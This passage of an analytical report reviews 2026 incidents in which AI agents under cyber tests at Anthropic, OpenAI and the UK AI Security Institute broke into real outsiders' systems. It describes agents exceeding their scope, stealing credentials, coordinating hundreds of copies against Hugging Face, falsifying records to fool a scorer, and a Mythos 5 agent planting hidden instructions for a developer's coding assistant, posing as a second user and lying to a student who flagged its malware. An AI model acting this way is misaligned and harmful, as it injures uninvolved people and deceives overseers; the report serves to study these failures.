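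But the gap between 97 and 7,800 depends entirely on how fast somebody removed the package, not on the agent's planning. The agent also took the package's name from a fictional document rather than choosing it for its reach. A different document could have contained a name that thousands of real programmers type by mistake.

### A research model stops, and an older model can't

The unreleased research model was about as capable as Mythos 5. It worked on its intended target until the test system shut that machine down at its 24-hour limit. The model then went looking for the machine and reached the real internet.

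The agent then ran experiments to find out whether this internet was real. After reasoning at length about the results, it concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets and assumed that the machines it found near its own were other contestants' targets. It broke into one company's system, downloaded files and installed a script to control the machine remotely. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

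In July, Anthropic took it as a hopeful sign that the newest of the three models was the only one to stop on realising that its target was real. The September analysis made this look less encouraging. When researchers replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later in the other replays, but Anthropic may have been lucky that it stopped in the original run.

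The January case involved an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6, a copy saved partway through training. The agent accidentally made its own target unreachable, which left the exercise impossible to solve. It understood this and tried to end the exercise, but another configuration mistake stopped the command from working. The agent tried to give up seven more times during the run.

With no way to stop, the agent carried on looking for the flag. It found an outsider's machine and assumed it was part of the exercise. A password in a file gave the agent administrator control. It then collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to get into, and read one person's private information. The run ended when the agent used up its computing allowance. In one summary, Anthropic says the model broke into "third parties", but the detailed account describes a single affected party.

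Anthropic is less worried about this case than about the others, largely because the agent tried eight times to stop. That is a sensible way to judge the model, but the attempts made no difference to the person whose information the agent read.

### Easy break-ins that the victims missed

The agents broke in without sophisticated hacking. Anthropic says the agents in the three cases it reported in July used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and parts of a system that required no login, rather than complex vulnerabilities. The software developer Willison (2026) called the cases similar to OpenAI's but "less impressive".

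An attack that takes little skill can be worse for outsiders than a sophisticated one, because many models, including older ones, can exploit weak passwords. Only the best models could have broken in if it had taken rare skill. However, a victim can fix a weak password much more easily than a flaw that nobody knew about.

By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed the activity. Anthropic wrote in the report that the affected organisations in general hadn't detected it, though it can only have known this about the two it had reached.

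According to Anthropic, none of the four agents tried to hide what it had done, but at least two organisations still missed the intrusions. This weakens one of the better reasons for not worrying about agents without strategic skill, which is that they are clumsy and people will catch them. Anthropic wasn't watching closely either. It had mostly run automated checks on a sample of its test records after the fact, and no person stepped in to end any of the seven runs.

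Anthropic reviewed its own records and found no sign that any agent had a goal beyond its exercise or worked with other agents. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, which is more than 1,000 pages long, but said in July that it was withholding the others to protect the victims. The agent's actions support the finding, at least in the published case. It stopped pursuing cryptocurrency as soon as it had an email address, which an agent secretly after money would have had little reason to do.

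### How serious the damage was

All four cases rate as moderate for the main victim on the scale from minor to catastrophic. On the evidence so far, none reached the serious level.

| Case | Level | What could change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Moderate | Proof that the attack caused the server failure, and that the failure lasted |
| Mythos 5 | Moderate for the vendor whose database it entered, minor at most for the other systems' owners | Evidence that the agent took or damaged something important in the database |
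| Research model | Moderate | Evidence that someone else used the remote-control script |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Moderate | Evidence that someone else exploited the weakened settings |

These cases only partly fit the moderate level, which describes an intrusion that the victim contains within days. The intrusions did end within days, but mostly because an agent ran out of time, computing allowance or access. The earliest case in the July report dates from April, and Anthropic told the victims only on 27 July. That case was probably Opus 4.7's, since that was the oldest of the three models. If so, a business did not know for about three months that an intruder had copied its users' data and some of its credentials. The victim of the January intrusion went even longer without knowing.

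A criminal with the same credentials could have done a great deal of damage in three months. There is no sign that anyone did anything with them, which partly supports the sceptics. The agent's task was to find a flag, so it had no use for the rest of what it collected once the run ended. Its narrow scope didn't prevent the intrusion, but it probably kept a moderate incident from becoming a serious one.

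That protection did not help the user whose account the agent deleted, because the deletion needed no follow-up. It also depended on the stolen data staying with Anthropic and its partner. An agent that had posted the credentials publicly would have made them available to people with longer plans.

Nobody can yet estimate what the four cases cost. Anthropic hasn't named the victims, and its reports give no figure for what they spent on investigating and repairing their systems.

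### Bad set-up or bad judgement

In July, Anthropic judged the cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. On this reading, the models followed the instructions of a faulty exercise.

This view has considerable support. Anthropic told the models to break into a target, told them that everything around them was simulated, and never said what was off limits. In one case the fictional target shared a name with a real company, and in another the command for quitting didn't work. Six weeks later, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported on the fuller analysis and still concluded that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out".

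Suppose a film director tells a stunt performer that every house on a street is part of the set, and asks him to fetch a letter from one of them. If the performer climbs through the window of a real house, most people will blame the director. They will blame the performer more if he finds a warm dinner on the table, says the house looks lived in, and searches the bedrooms anyway.

Something similar happened with Mythos 5. Soon after it reached PyPI, it wrote in its reasoning that the site "smells like the REAL internet" and that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the systems around it gave the year as 2026. It took the date as proof that the environment was staged, but the year was in fact 2026. When security scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted actors.

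Anthropic moved away from its first interpretation in two steps. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic still blamed operational security, but also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It acknowledged that the set-up had contributed to the behaviour.

By 9 September these faults, now called "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", had become the main subject. Anthropic acknowledged that its July claims about what the models believed had been too strong, because its only evidence was what the models had said they believed. It had since found, for example, that separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the evidence from the run piece by piece, judged 79% of it to be signs of a real system. The agent had clearly recognised only about 1% during the run. Anthropic also looked for hidden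 doubts in the models' internal activity, but the results were weak.

The two faults don't apply equally to each case. Biased reasoning fits Mythos 5 and the research model, which both explained away good evidence. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that agent had correctly identified its target as real but assumed it had permission and never checked. The July reading attributed the intrusions mainly to false beliefs about a simulation, so it never explained the case with the largest documented loss of data.

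The way Anthropic trained Mythos 5 may be part of the explanation. The company made two versions. It trained one partly on exercises that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewarded the model in those exercises only for accepting failure. It trained the other without these exercises and penalised it for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic chose the second version because employees found it much more usable and safety tests at the time showed only a small difference between the two.

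Anthropic is now fairly confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake and made the model's behaviour worse. This is plausible, because an agent that has learned to accept that some tasks can't be done has less reason to look for another way to finish them. But Anthropic found no single root cause, and the early Opus 4.6 broke into a stranger's machine even though it was quite willing to give up.

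Training may also have taught the models to expect simulations. Many of their training tasks use imitation websites and applications, so a model that concludes "this isn't real" has usually been right, though that conclusion was wrong on PyPI. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the situation wasn't real.

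Both explanations are needed. Anthropic believes that none of the cases would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended, which is hard to dispute. But an open connection explains only how the agents could reach strangers, not why one of them went on to search for cryptocurrency or delete somebody's account. The September reading is also less flattering to Anthropic than the July one, which is some reason to trust it. It still partly serves the company's interests, because Anthropic cites the cases to support an industry-wide slowdown in AI development, which it already favoured.

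The difference matters to outsiders because a company can close an open connection, but a model's tendency to push on with a task remains wherever the model is used. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack anything, and that its customer filters would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth. Its tests of other safeguards were less reassuring, and one of its after-the-fact monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 run.

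Even if the July reading were completely right, third parties would still have reason to worry. It would mean that well-behaved agents had broken into real organisations because of a false sentence in a prompt and a mistake in a network set-up, which are both common kinds of error.

### METR's investigation

An independent account would help settle some of this. By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four cases. The agreement gives METR access to test records from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. It was to run for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

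Eight weeks from the announcement would have been early November, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by 5 December 2026. It has published other work on Anthropic since the announcement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, gives METR's view of a company document from August, based only on that document. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

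METR could freely share the broadest conclusions about risk from its November assessment, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. An account of the break-ins might need fewer cuts of that kind, though it would still have to protect the victims. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from 15 October, promises that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments and says that a METR team has started to receive access similar to an employee's.

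For now, anyone can read the Mythos 5 transcript and compare the upload with PyPI's records. For the other three cases, including the one in which an agent copied the data of more than 400 people, readers have to rely almost entirely on Anthropic's account.

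## The OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August investigating the case. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. It was published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report. Hugging Face had published two accounts in July.

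The attack was far larger than anything in the Anthropic cases, where each agent worked alone. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face.

The three investigators had far more material than they could read, so they gave most of it to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They found that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the attackers' point of view. OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential details. Many of the counts are therefore approximate. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

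### A test with impossible questions

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag exercise. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve the flag. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, and a research model that it never meant to release. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

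Some ExploitGym tasks can't be solved, because the weakness offers no way to reach the flag. The test's creators didn't intend this, but they estimate that it affects 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents were more likely to join the discussion the longer OpenAI let them work, and some had large enough budgets to run for days.

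OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. Agents in training had been leaving messages for one another on an internal software system since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. By 4 July the agents were using the internal system so heavily that it went down. After discovering that agents had gained administrator access, OpenAI's staff rebuilt the system and restarted the security tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't realised that the agents were communicating.

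### From 8 to 21 July

The dates below are in Coordinated Universal Time and combine OpenAI's timeline with that of Wijk and colleagues. "Production" servers are the live machines that run a company's service, and a cluster is a group of computers managed as one system.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents get past OpenAI's isolation and reach the internet. Late that evening, an agent with an impossible task starts the main message board. |
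| 9 July | Agents take over a customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud computing company, and use it as an outside base. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shares them. |
| 11 July | Before dawn, an agent extracts credentials from a Hugging Face production server. In the afternoon, another runs its own commands there. Hundreds of agents join during the day. |
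| 12 July | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop at about 01:30. Others reach more clusters and copy private data. |
| 13 July | Agents copy private source code. Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
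| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents that have broken into its own research systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two attacks and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |

The agents carried out much of the intrusion in a single day. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, citing Hugging Face's second account, dated 27 July, reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, of which 7,677 took place on 11 July.

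Lowenstein Sandler's figure of four and a half days seems to cover the whole campaign, including preparations on other people's systems. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's estimate that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. OpenAI didn't learn that its agents were responsible until a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of what agents write in their reasoning, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents had been discussing how to cheat since 8 July, although such a claim is easy to make in hindsight.

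### The damage to Hugging Face

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production workers, the machines that process datasets, and gained full control of at least one underlying machine. They obtained administrator-level access to one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, and Hugging Face's private network and staff messaging service.

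Hugging Face had to respond as it would to a criminal attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It hired outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens, which made work for people whose accounts the agents may never have touched.

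When Hugging Face staff gave the attack logs to commercial AI models for analysis, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to run a freely downloadable model on its own machines instead.

Hugging Face's customers lost much less than the company did. According to the company's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym. The only customer records they read were technical data about searches. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and it checked that its published software was clean.

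OpenAI reports that one agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, and that others stored stolen material, including temporary credentials, in a Hugging Face dataset that was public at the time. Agents encrypted some of what they stored, but a stranger could still have obtained useful material, which was much less likely in the Claude cases. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face reports that anyone did.

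The agents also used services and accounts belonging to other outsiders. Modal says that its platform was not compromised, but the agents had full control of one customer's workspace there. They also stored files and tools in an account on a service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", using a password that someone had already leaked. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 August that the agents had hacked four services besides Hugging Face. The other two may be a web-testing tool and a website-screenshot service, since OpenAI's later report says that agents sent requests through both. The full list could be longer, because the work that Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI did not include examining whether agents on the message board attacked anyone besides Hugging Face.

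### What it cost, and how serious it was

Nobody has published a figure for Hugging Face's costs. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The computing power was meant to help build cyber defences, so the $100 million isn't an estimate of the damage. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* noted that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to provide it. TechSpot reported that Delangue isn't suing OpenAI.

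OpenAI's own losses are a little easier to see. It shut down the service its agents trained on, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that some training of its newest models stopped for two weeks.

Schneier, a security expert, asked why prosecutors hadn't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and how the case differed from the Morris worm. Hugging Face's response almost certainly cost more than the act's $5,000 threshold. The obstacle is intent, because OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside the test, whereas Robert Morris released his worm on purpose.

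On the scale from minor to catastrophic, the harm to Hugging Face was moderate, near the top of that level. The agents took private code and a large number of credentials, and the company shut them out within days. It has not reported that its service stopped or that any data was destroyed. A very large bill, or later harm from the stolen code, could raise the rating to serious. For the Modal customer and the account holder at "Organization 1", the harm looks minor or moderate, depending on what the agents could see there.

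Serious damage was at least within the agents' reach. One agent had a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's production machines. It wrote that using the key this way would pose huge ethical risks, and left the machines running while it carried on with other parts of the attack. On 13 July, agents also altered a private code repository and proposed adding the change to Hugging Face's software. The change never reached a release, and the agents seem to have wanted only to run a command on the company's systems. But many organisations download models and software from Hugging Face, so anyone who could get a harmful change into a release would be well placed to carry out a supply-chain attack on them.

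Hugging Face was therefore partly lucky, because it had no control over two things that limited the damage. The agents had no use for a ruined service, and at least one could have caused an outage but held back.

### The check that nobody had switched on

By the time the agents broke into Hugging Face, they could generate the correct flag for any of their tasks. They had figured out how within hours of finding one another, and one of them had confirmed that the method worked. They could have submitted those flags and received full marks.

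The agents held back because they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also examine their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. The conclusion was reasonable, since their instructions had also said that other approaches would fail, but it was wrong because OpenAI had not implemented the check.

The agents therefore spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. They tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones, to interfere with the scorer, and to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contain small tests in which an agent made the record differ from what it had done. The agents turned to Hugging Face because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could reveal how the scorer worked.

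Suppose a student has all the right answers to an exam, and the examiner will mark only the answers. The student thinks the examiner will also mark the working, and so breaks into a library to look for old marked papers.

METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Most people first heard that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions, which is what Hugging Face believed. OpenAI's August report still describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

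The evidence supports METR and Redwood, but less clearly than their statement suggests. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to label the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, allowing several motives per agent.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
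| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were labelled as mainly interested in the scorer, and roughly 30% as mainly interested in solutions or records. The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail, and they note that an agent could want records of other attempts either to learn about the scorer or to find solutions.

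As far as the investigators could tell, the attack didn't help the agents pass the test. One leading coordinator sent agents to check whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in the test. They found no connection, and the coordinator seemed to stop pursuing the idea. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators think some outside process ended them, probably before they could submit anything. By 13 July the remaining agents still had no general way to fool the scorer.

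The group achieved intermediate objectives such as getting into Hugging Face and copying private test data, but it did not achieve the attack's purpose, which was to pass the test by fooling the scorer. OpenAI's report says the group "successfully completed its objectives", which is true only of the intermediate ones. Some agents may have passed by submitting a generated flag, but they could have done that without breaking into Hugging Face.

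The agents found flaws that the software's makers hadn't known about, and Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called the attack "very sophisticated". Yet hundreds of agents failed to establish whether they needed to attack anyone. Their one excuse is that an agent stops when it submits its answer, so it never learns its score. The case fits the objection that agents with poor strategy gain little, but Hugging Face still had to rebuild its machines.

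The OpenAI agents had less excuse than Mythos 5 or Opus 4.7 for going beyond the limits of the test. Mythos 5 had explained away the evidence that its surroundings were real, and Opus 4.7 had assumed it had permission. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues sampled on this question, no agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. One wrote that the user had authorised only "target server, not HF infra". Another reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

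A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that even considered alerting a person to what was happening. None did.

### Work that outlasted a single run

Some of the agents clearly had aims that reached beyond their own task.

The agent that started the main message board had a limited budget. When a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, the first agent handed over its notes and research. The new agent then gave out hundreds of assignments. Other agents set up programs that would report on the scorer after their own runs had ended. One of these agents wrote that it would never see the results and that helping would be altruistic.

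Some agents risked their own tasks for the group. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing. One coordinator told a volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath", and the volunteer decided to go ahead. Another agent tried to delay and wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but then resolved to keep its promise.

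Many of the volunteers believed they were giving up little, because they had already seen a generated flag and expected the scorer to fail them for it whatever they did next. One agent with a large budget left gave this as its reason for agreeing, writing that its own prospects were perhaps "already near zero". According to the table of motives, only 21 of the 100 agents that joined the attack mentioned helping others.

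OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes the agents cooperated through improvised channels because this habit carried over. Some agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions.

But whatever caused the behaviour, an agent that gives up its own task to help a stranger with a different one does not have a narrow scope. If it sets up something to help others after its run ends, it doesn't have a short horizon either. Even so, Wijk and colleagues describe no group goal larger than beating the scorer, although many agents gathered access and credentials that they had no clear plan for. A group of agents can do more than any one of them could alone and still have a limited goal.

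It is unclear whether the damage required agents to cooperate. OpenAI attributes the main chain of steps into Hugging Face to one instance of the research model, which suggests that a single agent could have done much of it. Wijk and colleagues describe more handoffs between agents. In their account, one agent found the user credentials after others had asked for them, and then found the first way to extract data, while a different agent was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. In both accounts, agents shared what they found and others repeated it, which spread the intrusion to more machines.

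The case is therefore weak evidence about what a lone short-horizon agent could do. The Claude intrusions are better evidence, and they did less damage.

The agents cooperated, but they weren't good strategists. One proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as consent. Others reported patterns in the system's crashes that soon turned out not to exist. One agent volunteered to test a way of causing such a crash and did not return.

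On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had stored in one of OpenAI's systems, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's account contains no indication that the earlier agents had planned this. Runs that each end in a few days can apparently add up to a long campaign if each one leaves its tools where the next can find them. Here the victim was OpenAI itself, but the same could happen with credentials stolen from an outsider.

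### A step towards takeover, or a task that ran too long

After the investigation's report came out, Cotra wrote in a personal capacity that the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover that would begin inside an AI company. Cotra was measuring from the reward hacking that researchers knew of six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test so that its code would pass.

In a short time, the agents had become more numerous, cooperative, ambitious and deceptive. Cotra argued that another change of that size might motivate agents to keep a hidden group of copies running inside the company, and expected them to be capable of it within about six months. The hidden group could then weaken the systems meant to detect it and win over newer models, while the company handed those models more and more of its work.

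Newport attributes the intrusion to unpredictable output and sees no agenda behind it, because stealing the answers is a plausible step in a story about a hacking test. Newport points out that other powerful AI systems, such as the protein-shape predictor AlphaFold, never do anything outside their task. On this view, companies are at fault for letting such agents run for days unwatched. TechSpot reports that some security researchers also blamed human error, specifically a badly configured test environment.

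SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also says that the operator's speed and autonomy were new, but the techniques were not.

Newport's account explains well how one agent might come up with the idea of an attack, but it has more trouble explaining why so many others joined in. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that were already active on the message board before the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined it. Random errors would have sent them in different directions. Newport could reply that each agent had just read a stream of messages about the attack, so the most plausible next step was to join in. This is a good reply, and it doesn't require the agents to have had an agenda.

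But OpenAI's training records suggest that the behaviour followed a pattern. During one of the training runs behind the research model, the model more and more often probed parts of its environment that it wasn't supposed to touch. In some cases this earned it a reward, which would have taught it to do the same again.

The comparison with AlphaFold doesn't help Newport's argument much either, since AlphaFold has no tools for breaking into anything. Newport also thinks agents built around language models will inevitably act erratically. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to break into out-of-scope systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. If that result holds up, erratic behaviour depends heavily on how people run the agents.

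There is no agreed measure of the distance to a takeover, so Cotra's "more than halfway" is an impression, although Cotra had studied the transcripts. The evidence is strongest on scale and cooperation, which nobody had documented at this level before, and weakest on deception. The agents falsified records to fool an automated scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. Cotra accepts this, but thinks the agents could easily have hidden better if they had been trying to fool human investigators.

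It is also unclear how reassuring the agents' poor strategy is. They attacked a company over a check that nobody had switched on, so they don't seem ready to take over anything. But the mistake came from one false belief about the scorer, and better models may make fewer such mistakes. Cotra's six months end in late February 2027.

If Newport is right, the attack is good evidence that software with no agenda can break into a company that had nothing to do with its task. It is weaker evidence if Cotra is right that the agents were already beginning to have an agenda.

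## Test agents that reached outsiders at the UK AI Security Institute, Meta and Google

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of their testing systems. AISI is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. One of its test agents, working largely alone, had been trying to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. The attempt failed, but over the next two months Meta and Google confirmed that their models had broken into real companies during tests.

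### Two practice networks and an open connection

AISI was comparing two practice networks, one of them new. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. OpenAI (2026) said each agent had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag.

AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, which meant that no agent had to break out of anything to get online. AISI had also switched off the models' hacking filters, as Anthropic had in its tests. Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents started attacking real targets under those conditions.

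But these agents had clearer limits than the ones in Anthropic's cases. OpenAI says their prompt listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits. The prompt had no instructions about what they could use the internet for, and none against deceiving people. AISI says it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

In a number of runs, agents on the harder network received the prompt for the easier one by mistake, so they wrongly believed that they could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. This may have pushed some of them towards extreme methods, as the unsolvable ExploitGym tasks seem to have done at OpenAI. It can't be the whole explanation, because agents with the right prompt behaved the same way in some runs.

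AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions had no known effect on anyone. In one, the agent used a GitHub credential that another lab's agent had left in public view and registered accounts with outside companies. In the other, it exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet. OpenAI says the set-up didn't work and there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

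Some agents also helped later ones. One posted public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. As with the keys that agents left behind at OpenAI, what one run produced remained after the run ended, although the agents were still trying to solve the same exercise.

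### How the agent picked a stranger

In the worst run, the Mythos 5 agent found its victim by searching GitHub for words related to the exercise's setting. The search returned a project that looked connected to the task. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, which summarises AISI's technical report, adds that activity around this project led the agent to a second developer.

According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the domain in one developer's email address also appeared in the practice network's record of recent internet look-ups, which seemed to confirm the link. The agent concluded that the developers were part of the exercise and that infecting their software would give it control of a machine it had to attack.

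Both clues were extremely weak evidence. The agent had searched for projects that matched the exercise's theme, so it was bound to find one. The look-ups were for common services, including an email provider, and did not point to this developer in particular.

AISI's researchers later recreated the run and asked Mythos 5 whether the project's maintainer, the person who decides what goes into its code, was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed to a project file containing instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent or a planted character. Many human programmers who use the assistant keep such a file.

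Mythos 5 also argued in a circle, reasoning that no proper exercise would require attacking an uninvolved person, so the person it was attacking must be part of the exercise. This assumes that the exercise required the attack, which it didn't. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly bad arguments for the opposite conclusion, that the maintainer was real.

AISI says the evidence is mixed on whether the agent knew during the original run that it was acting in the real world. Its reasoning sometimes suggested that it did and sometimes that it thought it was still in the test. The plan could not have worked. The maintainer had no connection with the practice network, so accepting the malicious code would not have brought the agent any closer to the flag.

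### The attempt to win approval

The target was a project called myNetwork. Anyone can propose a change to a public GitHub project, but someone who controls the project has to accept it. The agent therefore needed either that person's approval or their credentials, and it tried to get both.

The agent hid malicious code in a purported crash fix, and wrote that it had reviewed the change and believed it was ready. On another project by the same developer, it posted a bug report with hidden instructions meant for the developer's AI coding assistant. It emailed two developers under invented names, and some of the emails carried malicious downloads meant to steal their GitHub credentials. It also left the next AI agent a fake automated message with a false report that the change had been approved.

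Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, then publicly warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent edited the change to look harmless and replied that nothing in it downloaded or executed anything. It also claimed to have left the suspicious code in by accident after private testing. In another reply, it wrote, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*).

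The agent then joined the discussion from a second account, posing as a myNetwork user who had checked the code and found no malware. In its reasoning, it had planned to post this message a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that it would read "as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent also used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification".

The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the effort lasted 34 hours. Anthropic had found no attempt at concealment in its own four cases, but its analysis of the UK run describes severe overreach and dishonesty, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

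The cover-up suggests that an agent can hide what it does without having a long-term plan. AISI says nobody instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and that the deception was a by-product of trying to finish the task. Each lie was a response to the latest obstacle. When Demir objected, the agent invented someone to give a second opinion. That takes tactical competence but very little strategy, and it almost worked on Demir, who told Reuters that the replies from the two accounts had made him doubt his own conclusion.

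### What stopped the harm

Demir ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then closed the proposed change for security reasons. GitHub had also suspended one of the agent's accounts over malicious projects the agent had created, and the agent had appealed.

According to a figure in AISI's technical report, which Willison describes, the agent briefly had access to an outsider's system when a suspicious member of the public tested some of the malicious code. The code ran in an environment built to contain it, so the access did no known damage. If the same person had run the code on an ordinary computer, the incident would have been an intrusion rather than a near miss.

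AISI's staff began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes of the traffic alert, and within an hour they had terminated every run and isolated the machines. The out-of-scope activity had started on 25 July, though it may not have been continuous. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for monitoring these tests as they ran. The agent had been considering continuing under a new identity, so the alert may have kept it from affecting other people.

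AISI called the margin between failure and success "narrow" in several cases because the outcome had depended on people being vigilant. No technical barrier would have stopped the maintainer from accepting the change. Demir had no duty to look at it, and a tired volunteer might well have accepted a bug fix that two apparently friendly users were vouching for.

According to Chaos Labs, AISI found that earlier versions of the agent's malicious code could have compromised developers or users if the maintainer had accepted the code and someone had run it. The agent's choice to make the final version depend on an address inside the practice network also reduced the danger, because that version would not have worked anywhere else.

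### What a near miss can show

The UK case is strong evidence of what an agent will attempt, even though the attack failed. Mythos 5 invented people, lied to a stranger for hours and tried to steal credentials.

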